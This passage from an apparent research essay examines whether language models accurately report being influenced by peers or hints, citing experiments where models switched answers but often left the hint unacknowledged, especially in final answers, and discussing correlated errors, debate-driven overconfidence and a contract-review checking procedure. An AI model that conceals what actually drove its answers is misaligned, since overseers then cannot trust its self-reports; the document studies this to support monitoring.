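To report accurately whether its peers influenced its answer, a model would have to predict what it would have answered without them. If it received their answers before giving its own, it has no earlier answer to compare. Models did poorly at a similar task in Ackerman's Second Chance Game, and Asch's students did not reliably report their own conformity either.

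A user can test a model's claim that its peers didn't influence it by recording its answers before and after it sees theirs, then asking whether they had any influence. The user can then compare how often the model denies influence when it has switched to the peers' answer with how often it does so when it hasn't. If a model switches in 30% of trials, and denies influence in 85% of those and 95% of the others, a denial should lower the estimated chance that it switched from 30% to only 28%. The user also needs a control round without peers.

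A model's denial that its peers influenced it can be false even if its answer didn't change. Peers who agree with the model may make it more confident, or stop it from correcting a mistake it would have found alone.

Young's tests with hints are the closest evidence on such denials, although those hints were attributed to an expert or the model's own past answer, not to a group. When the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, models that switched to it acknowledged the professor's influence in 53.9% of cases. When the claim was that the model itself had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged its influence in 35.5% of cases. The rate was nearly 80% for hints about breaking rules, such as a leaked answer key.

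The rate for the professor depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, which accepted any matching phrase in the reasoning, gave 97.3%. The stricter judge counted only reasoning that relied on the hint. A model can mention the professor, appear to work out the answer independently, and still reach the professor's option. Someone monitoring a group of models can therefore find mentions of peers easily, but can't tell from a mention alone whether the model relied on those peers.

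The 35.5% may also be too low. The supposed earlier answer produced only 650 switches, against 2,034 for the professor, so accidental switches could make up a larger share of the 650. Just moving the wrong option to the top of the list produced 186 switches. If any change to the prompt would have produced about that many, more than a quarter of the 650 were not caused by the hint, and there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases.

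Users who see only the final answer miss most acknowledgements of the hint. By a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a final answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include much of the reasoning. Whichever explanation is right, a final answer that doesn't mention the hint is not evidence that the model ignored it.

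### How much agreement adds

When self-reports are unreliable, it is tempting to rely on agreement between models instead. If five models are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

If five models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single model.

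Shared errors reduce the value of a unanimous answer even more. Suppose the five models answer two-option questions, giving one shared answer on half of them and answering independently on the rest.

| Errors | Majority is right | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 99% |
| Shared on half the questions | 77% | 74% |
| Always shared | 70% | 70% |

If the models' errors were independent, five models would rarely all be wrong together, so unanimity would be excellent evidence. In the mixed case, most unanimous answers come from the questions where the models share an answer, and unanimous answers are right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for a single model. Models need not be copies to share errors this way, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, discussed earlier, found strong overlap even between models with no known connection.

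High confidence from all five models doesn't solve the problem, because models tend to find the same questions hard and may all be confident about the same misleading one. Discussion can make this worse by raising both confidence and agreement. In *CRAwDAD*, confidence rose sharply once two models had agreed on a final answer, and models were more likely to give way to a more confident opponent. If one overconfident model persuades the other four, their five confident votes provide little more evidence than the first model's vote alone.

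### Checking a group of models in practice

Suppose a company uses three models to flag risky clauses in contracts, and has 300 old clauses that its lawyers have labelled. It can use those clauses to check how accurate the models' statements about themselves are before relying on them.

The first step should be to collect each model's private answer, confidence and reasons in a separate conversation, and to hide them from the other models until all three have answered. The case for this step is mostly logical, because without a private answer nobody can tell whether a model changed its mind, and votes cast after a discussion are not independent. It is less clear whether a model should then see its own earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing it makes a model harder to sway, which could protect wrong answers as well as right ones.

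The labelled clauses also let the company measure confidence on its own task. There is strong evidence for doing this, because calibration and discrimination vary with the task, the model and even the wording of the prompt. If a model gets 80% of the 300 clauses right, leaving 60 errors, the company can estimate its AUROC to within about 0.07. That is precise enough to tell a useful signal from a worthless one, but not to rank two similar models. The debate results are a reason to measure confidence again after the models have talked, although it is an inference that the same inflation would occur when they check contracts together.

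Next, the company can test how each model responds to peers who agree with each other. It shows the model two scripted peers who both give the wrong label for some clauses and the right label for others, then compares the results with a second round that has no peers. Experiments with both right and wrong peers give good support for this step. The scripted peers should give plausible arguments like those the real models write. The company would still be assuming that behaviour with scripted peers predicts behaviour in a long live discussion.

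The results should be weighted by how often each situation occurs, which the company can count from the private answers. Suppose that, in 1,000 clauses, a model is wrong while both others are right 100 times, and right while both others are wrong 40 times. If it accepts half of the 100 corrections and gives up a fifth of the 40 right answers, it gains 50 correct answers and loses 8, a net gain of 42. A model that always followed the other two would gain 60. If the two counts were swapped, the first model would break even and the one that always followed would lose 60. So the company can't choose the best level of resistance without knowing how reliable the other models are.

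The company can compare a model's stated reasons with its behaviour by rerunning some clauses where the model changed its label, once without the argument it cited and once without the votes. It should read the reasoning text as well as the final answer, where the developer makes that text available. The hint experiments are good evidence that stated reasons can leave out a real influence. Removing arguments and votes is a reasonable way to extend those experiments to peer influence, but it has had much less testing. Google's training run also suggests that a company training its own model shouldn't penalise it for mentioning that it followed the others, because the model may keep following them but stop mentioning it.

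Where errors are costly, the company needs a check that doesn't depend on the models. Contracts need a lawyer's review, while software could be checked by running the code. In research on self-correction, reliable outside feedback helped where a model's own review often didn't. The accuracy measured at each confidence level can help decide when to pay for an outside check. If a lawyer's review costs $20 and prevents an error that would cost $1,000, it is worth buying whenever the chance of an error is above 2%. If a model was right on only 93% of the labelled clauses where it gave 99% confidence, the expected loss on a similar clause is $70, so the lawyer should review it.

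The company should also send the lawyer a random sample of clauses on which all three models agree, because comparing the models can't reveal an error they share. If the lawyer reviews 200 of these and finds no mistakes, the error rate among such clauses is probably below 1.5%, and the company can reasonably stop paying for a review of every one.
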